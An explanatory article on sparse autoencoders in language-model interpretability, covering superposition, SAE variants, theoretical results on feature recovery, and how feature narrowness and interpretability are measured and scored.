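# Sparse autoencoder features and raw activation directions: which are narrower and easier to interpret

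## Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity, a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning, as a combination of a few units, called features, from a large learned set. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, and researchers mostly use it on language models. Much of its appeal comes from the claim that features respond to narrower ranges of input than the larger network's neurons do, and are therefore easier to label.

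### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. The list has a fixed length, which is 512 in the main pathway of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M. An activation vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is an arrow of length one, and its dot product with the activation vector is a number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction. One can try to interpret a direction by running the model over a large body of text and looking for what the tokens with high numbers have in common. Choosing which direction to examine is difficult because there are infinitely many. A "raw direction" is one that doesn't come from sparse training, such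 as a single neuron, a principal component (an axis along which the activations vary most) or a random vector.

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its results to it. The layer's attention heads move information between tokens, while its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each token alone. The MLP multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number separately, and multiplies by a second matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. A common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the MLP's neurons.

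ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so rotating the MLP's axes just before it would change the result. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes that matter in this way a privileged basis and typically reserves the word "neuron" for them. The residual stream has no privileged basis. Every component reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one could rotate the stream, apply the matching rotation to all the matrices, and get a model that computes the same function with different coordinates.

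Trained models depart somewhat from this theory. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) studied a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream had 1,280 coordinates. They found that 20 to 60 coordinates in a typical layer took extreme values, which would not happen if the axes were arbitrary. They ruled out two other explanations and tentatively attributed the extreme values to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales the update of each parameter separately. But a coordinate can take extreme values without representing anything, so there is still little reason to expect residual-stream coordinates to be meaningful. Outscoring them is therefore a weaker result for sparse autoencoders than outscoring MLP neurons.

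### Polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

MLP neurons are often hard to interpret too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated meanings, while a monosemantic unit responds to only one. No short label fits this neuron, and someone who took it for a citation detector would misinterpret its responses to Korean text.

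However, "unrelated" is a human judgement. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that a network may represent coherent categories for which people have no words. A unit that seems to respond to unrelated things could in principle track one of these categories.

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. It supposes that the model represents a large number $m$ of properties of the text, which may be called true features, and that each has its own direction $f_j$ in activation space. The activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum:

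$$x \approx \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j f_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the strength of true feature $j$ on the present input. Under the hypothesis, $m$ also exceeds the number of dimensions $d$, and nearly all the $a_j$ are zero on any one input. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are almost perpendicular. Because these directions are not exactly perpendicular, there is interference, meaning that when one true feature is active, others appear slightly active too. Since there are more directions than neuron axes, most of them cannot lie along an axis, so each neuron responds partly to many true features.

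The smallest case shows why sparsity lets a model store more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two true features, each either present or absent, that share one dimension. The model stores one as +1 and the other as −1, so that $x = a_1 - a_2$. A pair of ReLUs can then read the first feature from positive values of $x$ and the second from negative values. The scheme fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens on one input in 10,000 if each is present independently on 1% of inputs. A purely linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

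Elhage, Hume and their co-authors observed the same effect in small networks that had to compress five known properties into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important when the properties were present most of the time, but stored more of them in overlapping directions when they were rare.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons do not prove it, because they can arise in other ways. If two perpendicular directions lie at 45 degrees to the axes of two neurons, both neurons will respond to both properties, even though the directions do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a single on-off neuron has to help predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average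 prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the neuron with two meanings. Describing activations as a weighted sum of directions is also an approximation, since researchers have found representations that single directions do not describe well.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If each activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of directions, the next task is to recover the directions and their strengths from the vectors alone. This is called sparse dictionary learning. Each vector has fewer activations than there are strengths to find, so the problem is tractable only if we assume that nearly all the strengths are zero. Classical methods run a separate search for every input, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns to estimate the strengths in a single pass, which takes little enough compute to be practical for billions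 of activation vectors.

Training starts with a collection of activation vectors from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a given layer. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion. Each vector $x$ first goes through the encoder:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ is a direction that serves as a detector. The encoder subtracts a fixed offset $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ from the activation vector, takes the dot product with each detector, adds that detector's own bias, and sets negative results to zero. The output $z$ has one entry per feature, and the entry $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector:

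$$\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i d_i$$

Every feature thus has a direction $d_i$ in activation space, which the decoder scales by the feature's activation and adds to the total. This has the same form as the superposition formula, with learned directions where the hypothesis has true ones. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the loss:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

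The reconstruction term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The L1 term is the sum of all the feature activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. Researchers want to keep the number of active features small, but that number changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they penalize the sum of activations as a substitute. The directions $d_i$ must keep length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could halve its penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction, without using any fewer features.

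This loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. It does not measure whether those features make sense to a reader, and training uses no human labels.

The width $n$ of a sparse autoencoder is its total number of features, usually several times the number of activation dimensions and sometimes hundreds of times. L0 is the average number of features active on one input. Dividing L0 by the width gives the average firing rate, the share of inputs on which the average feature is active. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) trained autoencoders on the small model GPT-2 with a width of 12,288 and an L0 of 32, so the average feature was active on one token in 384. The width and L0 alone determine this low rate, regardless of what the features mean.

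A low L0 and an accurate reconstruction also do not guarantee an informative result. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) note in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active feature per input could reconstruct every input perfectly by having a feature for every possible activation vector. Such an autoencoder would reveal no structure in the activations.

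### Variants and transcoders

The L1 penalty penalizes the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it pushes the strengths of features that are present below their proper values. Newer designs select which features are active without penalizing activation size.

- TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced the idea for images, and Gao and colleagues brought it to large language models.
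- BatchTopK keeps the $k \times B$ largest outputs across a batch of $B$ inputs, so that one input can use more features than another. In the GPT-2 experiments of Bussmann and colleagues the number ranged from a single feature to more than 80.
- JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, sets anything below it to zero and leaves anything above it unchanged. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train it with a penalty on the number of active features itself, using an estimated slope to get past the jumps.

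The papers introducing these variants compare them mainly on how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0. Bussmann and colleagues did not assess interpretability directly. They inferred that BatchTopK features would be about as interpretable as TopK features because the designs are similar.

A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as a sparse autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and learns to reproduce the layer's output (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, 2024), whereas a sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. A transcoder's features therefore describe a step of the model's computation rather than a state. Researchers mostly use transcoders to trace how features in one layer activate features in later ones. For example, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces these effects using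 a separate transcoder for each layer, each with 163,840 features.

### How the method reached language models

Sparse coding is much older than language models. In the 1990s neuroscientists decomposed natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns and found that the patterns resembled the responses of cells in the visual cortex. Early sparse autoencoders were also trained directly on images, such as handwritten digits, and learned features such as edges (*Position*, 2025). In 2021 Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to the residual stream of a language model.

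The superposition hypothesis gave researchers a new reason to do this work. Soon after the toy-model results of 2022, Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described a test on artificial activations whose true features were known. A one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered those features, though the researchers had not expected such a simple method to work.

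Two papers then applied the method to real models in the autumn of 2023. In September, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported results on the Pythia models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In October, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported learning dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. Both groups concluded, partly from ratings of how well a label fits, that their features were more monosemantic than neurons. By June 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. Researchers now use the original L1 design mainly as a baseline, and for models of one to ten billion parameters they most often report results for JumpReLU and TopK.

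### Four questions in one claim

The claim that features are narrower and easier to interpret than raw directions raises four questions that have to be answered separately.

A narrow unit is active on a small range of inputs, but those inputs need not share a meaning. A unit that fired on a random one in every thousand tokens would be narrow and meaningless. The firing rate of features is easy to measure, and the choice of L0 and width largely fixes it in advance.

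A unit is easy to label if a person or a language model, given a short description of it, can predict where it will be active. A broad unit can still be easy to label, as one that fired on every noun would be.

Features differ from neurons in that they point in learned directions, are far more numerous, and are inactive on most inputs. If features are also easier to label, comparing them with neurons doesn't show whether narrowness is the reason. A fair test has to vary narrowness while holding the directions fixed, for instance by taking the original neurons and setting all but their strongest activations to zero.

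Sparse autoencoder features could be expected to match either the true features that the model uses or the concepts that people have defined, and these may differ. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. Shi and colleagues observe that a network need not use a feature that people can describe well in words. A feature could therefore be narrow, and have a label that predicts its activity, without being part of how the model works.

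## Theory: why a sparsity penalty should produce narrow, nameable features

The argument for expecting interpretable features from sparse training is that a penalty on activity should make each feature respond to a narrow range of inputs, and that a narrow range should need only a short label. Small worked examples show that neither step holds in general. Several theorems give conditions under which a sparse autoencoder does find the true features, but the conditions are demanding.

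### How a penalty on activity narrows features

Suppose a model represents two true features by perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length one. Exactly one feature is present in each input, with strength 1, so every activation vector is either $f_1$ or $f_2$. An autoencoder with one unit along each direction reconstructs both vectors perfectly. On any input, only one unit is active, with an activation of 1, so the L1 term is 1.

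Now rotate the two units by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Perfect reconstruction is still possible, because $f_1 = (u_1 + u_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $f_2 = (u_1 - u_2)/\sqrt{2}$. But each input now needs two activations of size 0.71, so the L1 term rises to $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Activations cannot be negative, so the autoencoder would also need a third unit pointing along $-u_2$. For a rotation by any angle $\theta$ up to 90 degrees, the L1 term is $\cos\theta + \sin\theta$, which is lowest when the units line up with the true features. The reconstruction error is zero at every angle, so the penalty alone determines which units minimize the loss. It is lower when two units each fire on one true feature than when a unit like $u_1$ fires on both.

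The result depends on the two features never occurring together. If they always occur together at equal strength, every activation vector is $f_1 + f_2$. Two separate units then have activations that sum to 2, while one merged unit along $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty favors merging the features. Counting active units instead of summing activations would also favor merging, since the merged solution uses one unit and the separate solution uses two. No change to the loss would help, because the activation vectors all lie on one line and contain no evidence that there are two directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that, without additional assumptions, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate two true features that always co-occur.

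Most pairs of features presumably fall between these extremes. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, considered an autoencoder with three units and three true features. Features 1 and 2 are common and sometimes occur together, and feature 3 is rare. The autoencoder could give each feature its own unit, or it could use the third unit for the combination of 1 and 2 instead of feature 3. For perpendicular features of strength 1 and a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.1$, the combination unit lowers the loss by about 0.056 whenever features 1 and 2 occur together, provided that the encoder switches off their separate units. A unit for feature 3 lowers the loss by about 0.90 whenever feature 3 occurs. The combination unit therefore reduces the average loss more once the pair is more than about 16 times as common as feature 3, which is then left without a unit. Adding width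 may not solve the problem, because the extra units can represent further combinations, such as the same two features in different proportions.

A combination of this kind can be hard to recognise because it is narrower than either of its parts and can still have a good label. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for the token "the" in mathematical prose, but Till suggested that the model might instead have one true feature for "the" and another for mathematical prose, which the autoencoder had joined.

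*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, a follow-up from 2024, tested the idea on artificial data. Each input had one property from each of two pairs, like an object that is either a circle or a square and either red or blue, and a small network compressed the four properties into two dimensions. Autoencoders trained on those two dimensions mostly learned combinations, such as "red circle", even when the strengths of the two properties were independent. Commenters on the post objected that these activations vary most along the diagonals, so they give no reason to treat the original four properties as the right answer. The author who replied accepted this for the dataset in which the two strengths were always equal. The experiment therefore confirms the arithmetic, but it is debatable whether the autoencoders were wrong to learn combinations.

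Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, describe the conflict more generally. They assume that true features have perpendicular directions and are either present or absent. They compare mixed dictionaries, in which some units combine true features, with unmixed dictionaries, in which none do. In an unmixed dictionary, a true feature with its own unit adds its frequency to L0, and a true feature without one adds the same frequency to the squared error. L0 and error therefore always add up to the average number of true features present on an input. A unit that merges two features can lower this total, because a single activation removes the error of both. Whenever the best dictionary at a given L0 is mixed, an unmixed dictionary must have either a larger error or more active units, and the size of the increase depends on how often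 the features co-occur.

A higher penalty therefore does not always improve the features. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that autoencoders mix correlated features when L0 is too low, because mixing them improves reconstruction. The paper also found that autoencoders mix features when L0 is too high, because they then settle on degenerate solutions.

### From narrow features to short labels

Narrow features should be easier to label because there is less to explain about a unit that is nearly always off. Recording exactly which tokens a unit fires on takes one bit per token if it fires on a random half of them, but only about 0.011 bits per token if it fires on one in a thousand. Bricken and colleagues similarly argued that a feature that activates only in one rare and specific context can't be polysemantic in the typical way.

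That argument depends on the word "specific", and a low firing rate does not guarantee specificity. Suppose that DNA sequences and Hebrew text each account for one token in 2,000. A unit that fires on both is narrow, since it is active on only one token in 1,000, but it is polysemantic and its label has to list two unrelated things. A unit that fires on every noun is broad but has a three-word label. The narrow unit has the longer label, even though a list of the tokens it fires on would be much shorter. Label length depends on coherence, meaning whether the inputs share a property that people have words for.

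Measuring a unit's coherence, unlike its narrowness, requires a standard of similarity from outside the activations. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) describes one coherence score for images, computed by passing the images that activate a unit through a separate network and averaging how similar they are.

Trained autoencoders can contain narrow features that are not coherent. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders on text-embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. One autoencoder had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active on an input, so each feature fired on average on at most one input in 128. One of these features responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers, Kafka's *Metamorphosis* and questions about the robots in the *Transformers*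 films. An autoencoder with 131,072 features had separate features for several of these meanings, so in this case more width went with more coherence.

But narrowing a feature that is already coherent can make its label longer. When Bricken and colleagues increased the autoencoder's width from 512 to 16,384, the feature for "the" in mathematical prose split into several, including one for "the" in mathematics, especially complex analysis, and another for "the" in mathematics, especially topology and abstract algebra. Each fires on fewer tokens than the original and takes more words to describe.

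Bricken and colleagues also looked for a measure of description length that could stand in for interpretability. They hoped the best autoencoder would minimize the total information needed to specify both the autoencoder and the data. This total did not generally correlate with how interpretable the features seemed or how sparse they were. An autoencoder with hundreds of active features per input could score better than a sparser one if it reconstructed the data more accurately.

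### Sparse activity and a single meaning

Sparse activity alone is not enough to give each unit one meaning. Bricken and colleagues tried a simpler alternative to autoencoders, which was to train language models with sparse neurons. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, the neurons were not cleanly interpretable.

This is because, in their example, an on-off neuron achieves a lower loss by responding to two of four equally common, mutually exclusive features than by responding to one. A language model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. In the example, that loss falls by exactly the amount of information in the neuron's output. An on-off signal carries the most information when it is on half the time, as it is when the neuron responds to two of the four features, so two are better than one however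 sparse the layer is as a whole.

Sparse autoencoders train on squared reconstruction error, which changes the result of the comparison. Suppose the four features are perpendicular directions of length one, and a single on-off unit chooses between two output vectors. If the unit fires only on feature A, it reconstructs A exactly. The best output for B, C and D is their average, which has a squared error of ⅔, so the overall error is ¾ × ⅔ = ½. If the unit fires on A and B, every input is reconstructed as the average of two features, and the error is again ½. The L1 penalty then favours the single-meaning unit, because that unit fires half as often and its average activation is 0.29 instead of 0.50. When A is more common than the others, the single-meaning unit is better even without a penalty. If A occurs on 40% of inputs and the others on 20% each, its error is 0.40, against 0.47 for the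 unit that fires on A and B.

Switching to squared error therefore removes the incentive to put mutually exclusive features in one unit. There is still an incentive to merge features that occur together, because merging them lowers the penalty and need not raise the error.

### When recovery of true features is provable

Several groups have tried to prove that a sparse autoencoder finds the true features. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, assume that each true feature is independently absent with probability $S$, and that the model stores the vector of strengths $a$ as $x = W a$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Their autoencoder has no biases and no L1 term, and it uses the same weights to encode and decode. If the directions form certain regular patterns, such as opposite pairs or triangles, one solution that minimizes the reconstruction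 loss has the true directions as its weights. The resulting feature activations are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W a)$$

$z$ can still differ from $a$ because the directions overlap. In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, while the second and third point in opposite directions along the other. True strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 come out as 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so the second feature, whose true strength is the highest, has less than half the activation of the first, whose true strength is the lowest. In another example, three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 come out as 0.3, 0 and 0.

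Neither problem arises when only one feature is present, because it has nothing to interfere with. Accordingly, Cui and colleagues proved that the autoencoder recovers the true features as $S$ approaches 1, and that this solution is unique if the autoencoder's width equals the number of true features. The loss contains no sparsity penalty, so the guarantee comes from the sparsity of the data.

The theorem also requires that no two feature directions have a positive dot product. This is a severe restriction, because a space of $d$ dimensions has room for at most $2d$ such directions, while the superposition hypothesis allows many more. Cui and colleagues exceeded this limit in simulations with 200 true features in 20 dimensions. The average number of true features that activated a given unit still fell as the data became sparser, so the tendency seems to hold beyond the cases the theorem covers.

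Peng and colleagues allow up to $K$ true features to be present at once. They show that an autoencoder with too few units for all the true features will still recover the most common ones, those whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of the features it has no room for. If a feature's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, this guarantee covers only on the order of $\sqrt{m}$ features for an autoencoder of width $m$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096, up to an unspecified constant. In simulations, a much larger share of the features was recoverable.

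This theorem has several conditions:

- Activations must be exact sparse sums of the true features, and the autoencoder must use the right number of active features.
- Its loss must be within a constant factor of the best possible.
- For every pair of true features, each must occur without the other at least a fixed fraction of the time.
- No group of up to $2K$ directions, true or learned, may come close to cancelling out.

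When $K$ is at least 2, the condition about cancelling excludes by assumption any dictionary that holds $f_1$, $f_2$ and their merged direction, because $f_1 + f_2$ minus $\sqrt{2}$ times the merged direction is zero. Till was worried about this kind of dictionary, and nothing in ordinary training rules it out.

Peng and colleagues tested predictions of the theory on two embedding models. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 features had a close match in every larger autoencoder, up to a width of 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while principal components mostly shared almost none. So a good part of what these autoencoders learn does not depend on their width or training data. We would expect this if they were finding true features, though a bias common to all the autoencoders could also produce some agreement.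 *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also addresses agreement between autoencoders, proving under its own assumptions that two well-trained ones will have nearly the same dictionary.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a condition that any optimal solution of the L1 problem must satisfy, without assuming anything about true features. The condition relates the directions of the features to the values each takes while another is off. Two features easily satisfy it if each can still take its full range of values when the other is off. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", also satisfy it easily. But a feature for "labrador" that fires only when a feature for "dog" is firing fails the condition, and no optimal dictionary contains both unless their directions coincide. The penalty is lower with one feature for labradors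 and others for the remaining dogs, which is related to the problem researchers call absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses the same reasoning to explain why the parts of a split feature overlap so little, since any overlap would mean more active features.

This means the method itself can make features narrow. Even if a model had a broad feature for dogs, an ideal dictionary might divide it into mutually exclusive pieces. Dorrell also shows that this division has no natural stopping point. If an input activates two units with different directions, a new unit pointing straight at that input can replace both with a lower L1 penalty, as in the merged-pair example, where the penalty fell from 2 to 1.41. With unlimited width, the uninformative dictionary that Gao and colleagues described, which has a separate unit for every input,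 is an optimal solution.

Dorrell checked about 3,700 features of an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small and found no pair that violated his condition. He did find violations when he ran the same autoencoder on computer code or on French and German Wikipedia. For example, a feature that responded to islands and beaches in ordinary web text fired on nested indentation in code. A feature can evidently be narrow and coherent on the text used to train the autoencoder and mean something else on other text.

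Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion about hierarchies, proving that a wide enough autoencoder recovers when the broad feature is active and when each specific one is. The two results are compatible because they concern different objectives. An L1 penalty applies to every activation, so replacing "dog" plus "labrador" with one unit always reduces it. Peng and colleagues instead limit how many features may be active and add no penalty for activations within that limit. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation. A feature for text beginning with "a" faded as width increased and came back at the largest widths, but it did not fade when they let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features as the largest.

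Most of these theorems describe optimal or nearly optimal solutions, which training may not reach. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders with an L1 penalty on synthetic data. None recovered all the true features or merged pairs of them as the theory predicts, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that a particular training algorithm, which adjusts the biases during training, recovers the features if the data follow a certain statistical model.

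### What each architecture presupposes

All of this assumes that true features are single directions. For one feature to capture a concept, the concept must have a certain shape in activation space, and *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) found that this shape depends on the encoder.

A ReLU or JumpReLU feature is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Where a TopK feature is active also depends on the features it competes with, which suits TopK to concepts that differ in angle. But TopK uses the same number of features for every input, which builds in the assumption that all concepts need the same number of dimensions.

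Hindupur and colleagues tested these assumptions on artificial clusters of points, each cluster representing a concept. They scored features by F1, which reaches 1 only if a feature fires on every point in a cluster and on nothing outside it. In two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others. They never scored above 0.5 on a cluster closer to the origin, which no straight line could separate. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In a second test, five clusters varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively, and TopK explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when $k$ was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU did better because they can vary the number of features they use from one input to another.

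Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder called SpaDE, which activates features according to the distance between the input and a set of learned reference points. Its best features scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. They also scored 1 on parts of speech in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, where ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. SpaDE relies on its own assumption that distance separates concepts. The concepts in these experiments were also all mutually exclusive, the arrangement Dorrell found sparse dictionaries handle most easily.

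## How narrowness and interpretability are measured

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use indirect measures to judge what an autoencoder has found in it. Firing rates are easy to measure, but interpretability is harder because the result depends on which examples researchers choose and what they ask a person or a language model to predict.

### Firing rate, specificity and sensitivity

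Let $F$ mean that a feature is active on a token, and $C$ that some concept is present there. Then

$$\text{firing rate} = P(F), \qquad \text{specificity} = P(C \mid F), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(F \mid C)$$

Specificity in this sense is also called precision, and sensitivity is also called recall. Some papers instead follow medical statistics and use "specificity" for the share of inactive cases that a test correctly rejects.

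Bricken and colleagues examined a feature that responds to Arabic script, which a program can recognise because Unicode assigns Arabic letters to fixed blocks. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, so it is about 620 times as common there. Arabic script's share is only 25% where the feature is barely active, and rises to 98% where its activation exceeds 5.

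Bricken and colleagues measured specificity and sensitivity jointly by correlating the feature's activation with the program's output over 40 million tokens, and got 0.74. For two rare on-off events, the correlation is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.74 with a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This estimate is rough because the actual correlation also depends on how strongly the feature is active.

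The feature systematically misses some Arabic text. Many Arabic letters are split into two tokens, and the feature typically fires only on the second, while another feature fires on the first. It also missed five instances of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), and a different feature fired on exactly those five. Because a feature can have a single meaning and still miss part of a concept, specificity matters more than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity.

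A low correlation can also result from a flawed test. Another feature responds to base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters, but its correlation with a program that detects base64 was only 0.38. Bricken and colleagues attributed this mostly to the program, which also accepted hexadecimal strings, while the autoencoder had a separate feature for those.

Most concepts are harder to detect than a script. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. They found sensitivity particularly difficult to measure, because doing so requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept and because a feature may represent something more specific than its label suggests. As a basic check, they confirmed that a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired strongly on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's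 article about the bridge in several languages. One such success is weak evidence about features in general, and researchers have since found well-labelled features with poor sensitivity.

A feature's measured firing rate depends on the text used to measure it. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran autoencoders with about 131,000 features per layer on 10 million tokens of web text. On average, 15% of a layer's features never fired, compared with 1% on text closer to the autoencoders' training data. A feature can therefore look narrow because the sample contains little of what it responds to.

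### Strong and weak activations

The quickest way to label a unit is to read the passages that activate it most, but this can make a polysemantic unit look monosemantic. Suppose a neuron has activations of 8 to 10 on French text and 3 to 5 on recipes. Its 20 strongest examples would all be French, and "French text" would look like a good label even if most of the passages that activated it were recipes. Bricken and colleagues reported that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when judged only by their strongest examples.

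To avoid the problem, they divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and sampled uniformly from them. A human rater who did not know which units were features then judged each interval against the proposed meaning. In the example, recipes would appear in the middle intervals and contradict the label. Several later studies sample instead from deciles, each of which holds a tenth of the activations. Deciles weight each activation strength by how often it occurs, so rare strengths count for less than they do with equal intervals.

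Weak activations also matter for features. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are nearly all on references to the bridge, but the weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature is mostly active on text unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues were less concerned, because the largest activations have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They also found that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity with little loss of reconstruction accuracy. Both positions are reasonable, but they imply different labels, because the feature usually indicates the bridge only when its activation is above a high threshold.

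The choice of examples also affects the label. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from the strongest examples were concise and good at excluding inactive text, but missed more of the weakly active text. Labels written from examples across all activation deciles were sometimes too broad to be informative. A test that used only strong activations would not reveal that the first kind of label misses weakly active text.

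### Scores for written labels

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers use language models to write and test labels. One model, the explainer, reads passages that activate a unit and writes a short label. The scorer, which is another model or a separate run of the same one, uses the label to predict where the unit is active in new passages. Scoring methods differ mainly in what the scorer has to predict.

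The original method is simulation, which *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied to the neurons of GPT-2. The scorer predicts an activation for every token from the label, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. A label therefore scores well if it identifies the right tokens and their relative strengths. Bricken and colleagues used 60 passages of nine tokens, giving 540 predictions per unit, and took half the passages from across the activation intervals.

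Simulation tends to overrate broad labels. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision. It can still produce a high correlation if the test contains few other uses of "stop", because it then makes few wrong predictions.

A label with a high simulation score may still make many false predictions. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. It explained that, according to GPT-4, such a label accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated labels as predictions of when a neuron would be active. Even for the best-scoring 0.6% of neurons, precision was 0.64, so more than a third of the predicted activity did not occur.

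Paulo and colleagues argued that a label should work as a yes-or-no classifier. Since a feature is nearly always off, most of the variation in its activity comes from whether it is on at all. They proposed several cheaper tests of this kind:

- In detection, the scorer reads whole passages and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in each one. This rewards a label that identifies the right kind of passage, but does not test whether it identifies the right token or the strength of the activation.
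- In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on tokens that activate the feature. This rewards identifying the right tokens. A label that names a common word but leaves out the necessary context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so it helps to use both.
- In embedding scoring, a small network converts the label and the passages into vectors. The score is the probability that a random active passage is more similar to the label than a random inactive one, which is 0.5 by chance. This rewards similarity of subject matter and is the cheapest method, at roughly $50 per 100,000 features, compared with $588 for detection and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation.

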